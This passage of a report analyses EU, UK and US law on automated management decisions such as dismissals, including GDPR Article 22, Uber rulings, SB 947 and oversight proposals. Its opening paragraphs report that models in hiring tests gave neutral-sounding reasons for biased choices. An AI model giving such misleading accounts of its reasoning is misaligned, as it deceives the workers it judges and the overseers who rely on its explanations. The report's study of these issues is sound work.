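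The Andon Labs dismissal shows why the other items matter. The recommendation depended on the model, and news reports disagree about which model was in charge. A record containing only Luna's recommendation would also omit the staff's leading question, making it look as if Luna had raised the matter unprompted.

An employer should also keep the model's stated reasons, but not rely on them. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased choices. If the agent cites missed deadlines as its reason for recommending Rosa's dismissal, an investigator can test this by running the case repeatedly with and without her medical appointments in the file. Suppose the agent recommends dismissal in 17 of 20 runs with the appointments and in six of 20 without them, with the same late tasks in every run. The appointments clearly influenced the recommendation, even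 if the agent cited only the deadlines. The investigator needs the original prompt, data and model version for this test, and an employer that rents a model can lose access to it when the developer retires it.

Rosa would also need to get the records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley* ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that they can claim the same protection. Confidentiality may encourage companies to test, since the results can't easily be used against them, but it also keeps the best evidence from the people the software may have harmed.

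The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them. The plaintiffs had already asked some of these employers for the data, and the employers had told them to get it from Workday.

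## Which management decisions may not be fully automated under current law?

The applicants suing Workday want a remedy for past decisions that kept them from getting jobs. Some laws apply earlier and require a person to take part in the decision. The main ones focus mainly on decisions that end or suspend someone's work, or harm them about as badly, and they differ in how much human involvement they require. None of them stops an employer from letting software draw up a rota or score its staff.

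The European Union's data protection rules already apply to employers. California's new law on automated dismissals takes effect on 1 July 2027, and the EU AI Act's duties for employers start on 2 December 2027.

### What does "solely automated" mean?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract, and a large loss of shifts can be similarly significant. Article 22 protects employees, contractors and job applicants, whether or not the software that processes their data is AI.

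An employer may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. None of these exceptions fits a dismissal well. Employers have long dismissed people without software, so they can rarely show that they need it, and a worker who fears for her job can't consent freely. Even when an employer can rely on the contract or on consent, the worker can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person step in.

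An employer may not be able to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to somebody else. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan and sent the score to a lender, which turned her down. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the woman might have been unable to find out how SCHUFA had reached the score, because the lender didn't know. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody has objected.

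The same reasoning should cover a vendor that ranks a client's staff, if the client nearly always dismisses whoever comes last. This reasoning resembles Chang's test for when a vendor becomes an employer's agent under American law. But the court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and its case involved two separate companies. An employer that runs its own ranking software can argue that its manager made the decision, and a court then has to examine what the manager did.

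### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that question on 4 April 2023, in three judgments about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarizes one case, in which Uber had accused drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts without any personal contact. Uber said employees in its risk team had examined the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what they knew, how qualified they were, or that they had spoken to the drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement includes.

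The other two cases concerned everyday management. According to WageIndicator, drivers asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings, and they asked Ola about its "fraud probability score", "earning profile" and allocation of journeys. The court accepted that such systems can make automated decisions with significant effects, since they help determine what a driver earns.

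The court ordered Uber to explain the logic of the decisions but did not give the drivers their jobs back. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court refused to let Uber withhold the relevant details as trade secrets. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The Court of Justice has since been more cautious about trade secrets, holding in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

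Reinstatement is possible under Article 22, though the precedent is weak. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an earlier order that annulled automated dismissals and restored the drivers' accounts. Uber did not appear to defend that case, so the court never tested the evidence.

Regulators can also impose fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and closed them permanently if the low ratings persisted, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The French regulator notes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human intervened, which made it easy to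 prove that the decisions were "solely" automated. This happened between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

It is harder to judge whether a decision is fully automated when someone at the company clicks "approve". The Dutch regulator has addressed this in draft guidance, described in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, a reviewer needs real power to overrule the software, and approval as a formality is not enough. The guidance is not law, but it is consistent with the Amsterdam judgments.

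### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has a stricter rule for dismissals. It covers people who work through digital platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, and its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, end their contract, or do something equally harmful. The directive has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

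The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection might make some overseers bolder than the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed, who were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take action, such as changing the system or switching it off.

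Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported. Workers can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A worker who asks for a review must get a written answer within two weeks. If a decision has violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it cannot.

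These reviews could matter to many people. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, but even a much lower error rate would justify a reply within two weeks for someone who can't earn in the meantime.

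EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three states that had passed the required laws: Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Haász cites a count by the news site EUobserver that adds Lithuania, in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the directive's requirements. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

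The delay matters because workers normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their government has written it into national law. Until Germany does so, a courier in Berlin whose app account is closed has to rely on the GDPR and German employment law. The directive covers only platform work, so other employees, such as those at the hospital in the earlier examples, have to rely on the GDPR and their own country's employment law even after their government has implemented it. An equivalent rule for all employers is still only a proposal.

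### The AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act covers ordinary employers. It sets stricter rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used to recruit staff, to decide on promotion, dismissal and terms of work, and to monitor and evaluate workers. AI that allocates tasks also counts as high-risk if it does so based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

The law allows high-risk systems, but the developer must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must inform workers and their representatives before using the system on them. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it.

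The AI Act does not require a person to approve each dismissal in advance. An employer could meet the oversight duty by having a trained person monitor the software and step in when needed, even if it dismissed people by itself. The GDPR would usually prohibit those dismissals, so the two laws must be applied together. The main penalty under the AI Act is a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Act does not entitle a dismissed worker to get the job back.

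Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for employment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that in July the EU adopted an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which moves the date to 2 December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market can remain exempt until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies the conditions for this grace period. An employer that buys ranking software before the duties start and uses it without significant design changes could therefore avoid them for years.

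The law already bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and requires them to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who operate AI systems. The amendment kept the literacy duty with small changes, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Understanding how a ranking works helps a supervisor question it, but the literacy duty does not give her the authority to reject it.

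### Software that is not AI

Some management software will stay permanently outside the AI Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

If the hospital programs its attendance software to issue a warning after three late arrivals in 30 days, the software is probably not AI, because a person wrote the rule and the program just counts late arrivals. If the hospital instead trains a model on past dismissals and the model learns to penalize lateness, the Act applies, even if both programs warn the same people. The Baltimore warehouse's system might also have fallen outside the Act if it only compared each worker's rate and time off task with fixed limits.

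The distinction exists because a trained model may rely on patterns that nobody chose, whereas anyone can read a written rule and object to it. But either program does the same harm to a worker who was in the bathroom. Article 22 of the GDPR covers both because it depends on how much of the decision is automated, not on the technology.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

The European Commission presented its "Digital Omnibus" in November 2025 as a way to simplify the EU's digital laws. It included separate proposals to amend the AI Act and the GDPR, and so far only the AI Act amendment has become law.

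The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision just as well. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission could reply that the number of exceptions stays the same and that companies need clearer rules. The change could still be large for employees, since the main reason employers can't use the contract exception for dismissals today is that managers can make those decisions.

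Member state governments seem to have resisted the proposed new structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop it. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until they agree, the original Article 22 applies.

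### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 on 30 September 2026. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the United States in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, covers public and private employers and defines an "automated decision system" more broadly than the EU defines AI. The definition excludes databases and calculators, but it includes data analytics and statistical modelling as well as machine learning, provided that the system produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people.

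Under the law, an employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the system, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This gives the reviewer something close to a veto over the output, although the employer could still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

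The law's weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that went into it. The reviewer may also use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but doesn't have to. If software ranks a warehouse worker last because it logged her as away from her station for 40 minutes, the reviewer could confirm the log entry and go no further. The law doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the worker, spend a minimum amount of time on the review or have any particular training.

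After a decision that relies primarily on the system, the employer must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for questions. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Because these rights apply only after the employer has decided, they help her challenge a dismissal but not prevent it.

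The law also bans employers outright from using an automated system to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. These bans extend beyond discipline and dismissal.

### Who enforces it?

The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. Courts can also grant other relief, including punitive damages. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. Legislators also replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description of the data, and dropped account deactivation from the main rules. App drivers who work as independent contractors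 probably get no protection.

The hypothetical company above needed 33 hours a month to review its 100 most serious decisions, which would cost about $2,000 at $60 an hour. If all 100 were dismissals and the company skipped the reviews, it could owe $50,000 in penalties, at $500 per dismissal. Counting only those penalties, skipping the reviews saves money if the state catches fewer than one violation in 25. That is quite possible, because the Commissioner has to discover the violations, and an employer that hides its reliance on software won't send the notices that might prompt a complaint.

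Once the state shows that an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Either will be hard to prove if the employer has no records of its reviews. However, a union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the agreement offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

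### The bill that Newsom vetoed

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the Legislature in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Labor Code to regulate automated decision systems in employment*, it covered hiring, promotion and monitoring as well as discipline and dismissal. Employers would have had to give written notice before using a system, keep a list of the systems they used, and tell job applicants about them.

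Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He agreed that automated systems can harm workers, but objected that the notice rules would burden even businesses using harmless tools and that the restrictions were too broad to target actual misuse. He also pointed to the state's new privacy regulations, which dealt with some of the same concerns.

SB 947 addresses these objections by requiring less than SB 7 (2025). It leaves out hiring and promotion, and it requires notice after a decision instead of before. It also loosens the duty to review. SB 7 would have required a reviewer to gather other relevant information as well as examine the system's output, whereas under SB 947 the system's own data may be enough. Newsom's objection to the notices was reasonable, because an employee who gets one for every scheduling tool will stop reading them. That objection doesn't apply to the reviewer's duty to look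 beyond the system's data, which would arise only when somebody's job or disciplinary record was at stake.

The privacy regulations partly fill the gap. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant employment decisions must give notice and, in many cases, an opt-out or an appeal to a person. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves these regulations in place, so a large employer has to satisfy both.

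The Legislature passed another workplace AI bill, AB 1883, in the same session, and *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists it alongside SB 947. Passage alone does not make a bill law, as SB 7 showed.

### The United Kingdom, Illinois, Colorado and the ILO

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a company may generally make significant decisions about people by software alone. It must tell them about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for an employer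 to avoid the rules by having someone sign off on decisions without reviewing them.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, including by using postcodes as a proxy. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, but the Act does not require anyone to review the result. Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, would have given people an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it before employers had to comply.

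In 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli hope it will set a minimum standard worldwide. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, which must then implement it through their own laws.

### Five dismissals in ten minutes

Suppose software ranks 100 employees by performance. A supervisor receives the names of the bottom five and approves all five dismissals after spending an average of two minutes on each person.

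| Law | Is her approval enough? | What the workers can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably not, if she knew little beyond the ranking | Human intervention, an explanation, compensation and perhaps annulment |
| Platform Work Directive, where national law includes it | Only if she really made the decision | Written reasons, a review within two weeks, and correction or compensation |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Only if she had the training, authority and support to oversee the system | An explanation |
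| SB 947, from July 2027 | Only if she corroborated each result | A notice and a description of their data |
| UK law | Probably not, but the employer may automate the decision with safeguards | Information, a chance to reply and human intervention |
| Illinois law | The law doesn't require approval | A discrimination claim, if they have grounds |

Under the GDPR, the ten minutes the supervisor spent matter less than what she knew and could do. Two minutes per worker may be enough if she has managed all five for years, already doubted their work and has rejected names from earlier lists. If she has never met them and saw only their scores, her approval looks as symbolic as the work of Uber's risk team. The employer would then need an exception to Article 22, which would be hard to find.

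The same facts could satisfy SB 947, because a supervisor who checked that each worker's log matched the score has arguably corroborated the output with the data behind it. Merely agreeing with the list would not count as corroboration. If the state counted each of the five dismissals as one violation, the penalty would be $2,500, whereas the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

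The employer can also change which laws apply by changing the software. If the ranking comes from a written formula, such as sales divided by hours, the AI Act probably doesn't apply. The GDPR does apply, and SB 947 very likely does too, because a ranking by formula is a score produced by data analytics.

Ordinary employment law may also affect whether the dismissals are valid. Where workers can challenge an unfair dismissal, a court could reject all five even if the supervisor had spent a week on the list. Most American states offer no such protection, so laws on automation matter more there.

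### Who decides who gets the hard work?

The five workers may have come last because the same software assigned them the most troublesome records all year. The law regulates those assignments much less than the dismissals.

SB 947 does not require anyone to review a work assignment, however harmful, unless it amounts to discipline. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers can ask for an explanation and a review of decisions about access to work, but a person has to make the decision only if it is as harmful as a suspension. The AI Act covers systems that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, but not those that give each task to whoever is free. California's privacy regulations count assigning work as a significant decision, but a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if its system works as intended and doesn't discriminate.

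Lawmakers have good reasons to be cautious about restricting automated task assignment. A project manager may assign dozens of tasks a day, and a hearing for each would stop the project. A single bad task also does little harm, so its effect is hard to call "significant" under Article 22. In the Amsterdam judgments on matching drivers with journeys, the judges avoided this problem by looking at the allocation system as a whole. An employee could make the same argument if she could show that a year of assignments had kept her from being promoted.

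Discrimination law can also protect workers who have not been dismissed. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized riders who missed shifts, even when they were ill or on strike, by cutting their access to future shifts. The court could identify the harm because the same rule applied to every rider, but an AI agent that weighs each assignment separately may not follow a rule that a court could find.

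A review at the time of dismissal can easily miss the effect of earlier assignments, because they have shaped the work, personnel file and evaluations that SB 947's reviewer may consult.

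## What further oversight has been proposed?

Existing law focuses mainly on job loss, but by then software may have been shaping a worker's record for a year. Most current proposals would apply earlier, when an employer chooses a system or while the system assigns routine work.

### The Quality Jobs Act

The largest proposal is the Quality Jobs Act, an EU-wide package of employment rules that the European Commission is preparing. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, it would cover conventional employers such as the hospital. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November 2026 that Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, hoped for adoption in early December. The Commission had not published the Act by 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters. The workers wanted limits on subcontracting and stronger inspections, according to EFBWW, a federation of building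 workers' unions that helped organize the rally, but their demands did not mention algorithms.

The European Commission has only outlined the Quality Jobs Act's chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) gives the aims as "making automated decisions more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. In August, *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) reported that the Commission had not said whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. Agence Europe had earlier reported that some of the package might not be legislation. On algorithmic management, however, Agence Europe reports that the Commission has told Parliament it is committed to responding with "a legislative act", subject to its consultation of unions and employers.

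If the Commission adopts a proposal, Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws, which most countries missed. At the same pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would be due in national law in late 2031.

In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asks for rules covering every worker and employer in the EU. It uses the Platform Work Directive's definition of algorithmic management, which includes automated systems that only support a decision, whether or not they use AI. Including non-AI systems matters because most of the tools in the OECD's employer survey are not AI, as Stan points out.

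Under Parliament's recommendations, employers would have to tell workers in writing which systems they use, what data the systems collect, which decisions they influence and how people oversee them. Only 18% of people in work say they have had a detailed explanation of their employer's digital technology. Employers would also have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, working time or the allocation of tasks, which current law mostly does not regulate. But Parliament relies for the consultation on a 2002 directive that covers only firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country, so a business the size of Luna's shop would be exempt.

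Parliament also wants to ban some data outright, including workers' emotional states, their private communications and their location outside working hours. Its ban on all "special categories" of personal data, which include health and ethnic origin, could backfire. Rosa lost her job in the earlier example because the agent could not see that her absences were approved medical leave. A strict ban might stop the hospital from giving the agent her leave records, and might also stop an auditor from checking whether the agent treats ethnic groups equally. The hospital could solve the first problem by marking her dates as "excused" without giving the reason, but the audit would need an exception to the ban.

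Parliament's text says that human oversight should be continuous and cover *all* decisions that these systems make or support. An employer could manage this if it means having a person who watches the system and can step in, but no project manager could keep up if it means checking every task assignment.

### What unions and employers say

In January, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) asked for binding law. In July, its general secretary, Esther Lynch, complained in a statement published by industriAll Europe that the Commission's consultation "too often" avoided clear solutions. She said that promising to enforce existing rules or to raise awareness of problems "just does not cut it". The confederation wants a separate directive on AI and algorithms at work, including a right for workers "to challenge and overturn automated decisions", industriAll Europe reports. This would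 go further than California's SB 947, which gives a dismissed worker a notice and a description of her data.

Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, told Demokraatti in *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that she fears the political climate will weaken the new rules.

Employers' organisations start instead from competitiveness. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers across the EU, wrote, "Quality jobs are a result of competitiveness." Pape (2026) reports in *Towards a quality jobs act* that BusinessEurope also warns against rules that could undermine negotiation between employers and unions. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise similarly argues for respecting national labour market models, according to Lilliehöök in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*. The argument for protecting negotiation is a serious one in countries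 where unions and employers already settle most workplace rules together, but it offers little to workers without a union.

Germany's employers' confederation, the BDA, objects to the cost of further regulation. BDA (2026) cites an estimate that generative AI could add up to €330 billion to German GDP and says more regulation could jeopardise this. The estimate covers large-scale use of generative AI throughout the economy. Rules on how software may assign, rate and dismiss people would affect only a fraction of those uses, so the figure is almost no help in estimating what the rules would cost. The confederation's better argument, in BDA's *Position paper on the European Commission’s proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026), is that many EU and national rules already apply to these systems. An employer who has to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and national employment law can reasonably want the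 next law to replace some paperwork instead of adding more.

The most useful objection comes from Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, which wants the law to depend on a system's intended use and the severity of the harm it could cause, not on its technology. It points out that large industrial companies have drawn up shift schedules by computer for decades, and that a broad definition would subject those programs to new requirements. But the same principle also means that a simple attendance counter that dismisses people needs more oversight than a sophisticated language model that books meeting rooms.

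### Bargaining over the software

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers need more than consultation, and want collective bargaining to cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design. Employees who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it, because the employer has already signed the contract and chosen the settings. FinUnions' *Tekoälyn käyttö työelämässä tarvitsee sitovat pelisäännöt* (2026) similarly argues that participation must mean more than informing workers after the fact.

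In the hospital project, the staff's representatives might bargain over how the agent treats a task delayed by somebody else's late work, or how often it can give one person the dull copying. They might also insist that a bathroom break never counts as time off task. A vendor's product team that has never seen the workplace usually makes these choices, although the staff know what the logs leave out. The employer may also gain, since the University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) warns that an organisation's decisions may get worse when people do not understand how a system decides.

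Germany already has something similar. Employers there generally can't introduce technology that monitors staff unless the works council, an elected body of employees, agrees. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This gives employees bargaining power because the employer has to wait for the council's agreement or the board's decision.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that companies can consult workers without losing productivity. The three German firms in the OECD experiment kept their productivity gains when they did so. However, the experiment covered only three firms, and German managers are used to dealing with works councils, so the results may not apply elsewhere. It also tested only consultation, so it doesn't show what happens when workers can refuse.

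Bargaining has other limits. A majority could protect itself by disadvantaging a few colleagues, for example by agreeing that the newest staff always get the worst shifts. Software also changes faster than most collective agreements. Andon Labs' replays showed that replacing the model can matter as much as rewriting the handbook. If every replacement reopened negotiations, an employer might put off updates that fix errors. An agreement could instead require the employer to rerun a set of test cases after each update and negotiate again only if the results change by more than an agreed amount.

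*Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation on workplace monitoring that closed on 30 September, sets out three broad options, according to the law firm Littler. A milder option is a code of practice. It would create no new duties, but tribunals could adjust compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored it, according to another law firm, Birketts. This adjustment would help only workers who already have a claim, and they would still have to discover that software had contributed to the decision. A stronger option would require employers to consult and negotiate with a recognised union or elected representatives before introducing a system or substantially changing it.

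The University of Southampton recommends a duty to negotiate too, along with "workplace technology representatives" and a ban on fully automating critical employment decisions.

| Proposal | Who supports it | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling workers what a system collects and decides | European Parliament, unions | Workers can't object to rules they don't know about | Preparing notices, which people may stop reading |
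| Negotiating before installation | Aloisi and De Stefano, Southampton | Records omit what workers know | Delay, possibly repeated at each update |
| A right to get automated decisions overturned | ETUC | Wrong decisions stand because nobody has to reconsider them | Reviewers' time |
| No full automation of critical decisions | University of Southampton | No person considers a dismissal | Hours per case, if the person really decides |
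| Suspending harmful systems | Aloisi and De Stefano | A biased system keeps running | Keeping people who can take over |

### Matching oversight to the stakes

These proposals would be more workable if the level of oversight depended on how serious the decision is. Software could act alone when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as with a lunch rota. Moderately serious decisions would be checked afterwards, and a person would make the most serious ones, such as dismissals.

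Whether to check a decision *before* it takes effect depends largely on how much of the harm a later correction could undo. The expected benefit of an advance check is roughly

*B* = *p* × *c* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *h* is the harm that would remain even if somebody corrected it later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors. A badly chosen task might leave €10 of lasting harm, so checking it in advance is worth 0.05 × 0.3 × €10 = €0.15. Three minutes of a manager's time cost €2 at €40 an hour. A wrongful dismissal might leave €20,000 of lasting harm, even if the worker gets her job back after months without pay. Checking it is worth €300, and 20 minutes of review cost about €13. (The calculation leaves out correct decisions that the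 reviewer cancels by mistake.)

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, defined by the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and uses the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the agent or stop it. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so an employer can make even a very capable agent wait for a person.

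For dismissals, the manager should be closer to an operator than an approver, because the experiments on human review suggest that people tend to follow the advice they receive. The software would gather the records, and she would hear the worker and write down her own view before seeing any recommendation. This takes longer, but dismissals are rare enough for a well-run employer to have the time.

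Here is one way to place a manager's main decisions on the scale.

| Decision | Software acts alone | A person checks afterwards | A person decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Swapping shifts when both workers agree | The monthly rota, including who gets weekends | A large cut in someone's hours |
| Task assignment | Handing out routine tasks | Each person's total of good and dull tasks | Removing someone from a project |
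| Appraisal | Counting finished work | Draft comments and provisional ratings | A rating that decides a promotion or starts discipline |
| Pay | Adding up hours at agreed rates | Bonuses under a fixed formula | A pay cut or a discretionary bonus |
| Dismissal | Gathering records | – | Every dismissal |

The size of a single error is a poor guide to how much oversight a task needs, even for adding up hours, which looks like the safest task in the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes how faults in payroll and timekeeping software can cause systemic harm to wages. If a program drops five minutes from every shift, a worker on €15 an hour loses €1.25 a day and may never notice. For 2,000 workers with 220 shifts a year each, the loss is €550,000 a year. Somebody should therefore test the rule the software uses to calculate pay, though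 nobody needs to approve each payslip.

### When small decisions add up

Task assignment has the same problem, but it develops gradually. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Upwork who remain available for months while clients' invitations gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings help determine who gets the offers. The site never has to close a freelancer's account, so she receives no decision she could contest.

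A freelancer might start with 20 invitations a month and get 10% fewer each month because every lost job lowers her ranking a little. After a year she would get about 5.6 a month (20 × 0.9¹²), a fall of 72%. A site that made this cut overnight would probably have to explain it, but monthly cuts of one or two invitations look like ordinary variation in demand.

An employer can catch this by tracking outcomes for each person as well as each decision. One rule would require a human manager to review the case whenever someone's hours, offers or share of good tasks fall by a quarter within three months. The freelancer would reach that threshold in the third month, when her work is down 27%. The rule should compare her with people doing similar work, so that a quiet month doesn't trigger a review of everybody. It also needs a second, longer period, because a steady loss of 8% a month stays below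 the threshold at 22% over three months but reaches 63% over a year.

A review at that point might help her, because the manager can ask why she is getting less work and give her some of it back.

### Trials, audits and suspension

An employer can learn a lot by running a system for some months before giving it any power. During this trial, the software makes recommendations, managers decide as before, and the employer compares the two. The managers should not see the recommendations before they decide, because their agreement would then partly reflect how readily they follow advice. When a manager and the software disagree, someone should review the case without knowing which decision came from the software.

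Trials suit frequent decisions much better than rare ones. If a system makes no serious mistake in *n* cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 3,000 faultless task assignments, the employer can be fairly confident of an error rate below one in 1,000. After 60 faultless dismissal recommendations, which a large company might take years to collect, the rate could still be one in 20. A trial also can't show how staff will behave once the software's judgment counts, or how the software's assignments will change the records it later judges. The employer also needs to repeat at least part of the trial for each new model version.

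Independent audits face a similar shortage of cases. Suppose a system flags 5% of one group of workers for discipline and 8% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual statistical test, an auditor needs roughly 1,050 workers in each group. Few employers have that many, so the auditor would need to combine results from several of the vendor's customers or test the system on pairs of files that differ only in the worker's name. Paired files work even for a small firm, but they miss unfairness already in the records. An audit should use both methods where possible.

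An auditor appointed by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, and the *Mobley* ruling on confidential test data shows that workers may never see the results. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks to equality, health and autonomy before introducing a system and for as long as they use it. When an outside company supplies the software, they would hold both the employer and the vendor responsible.

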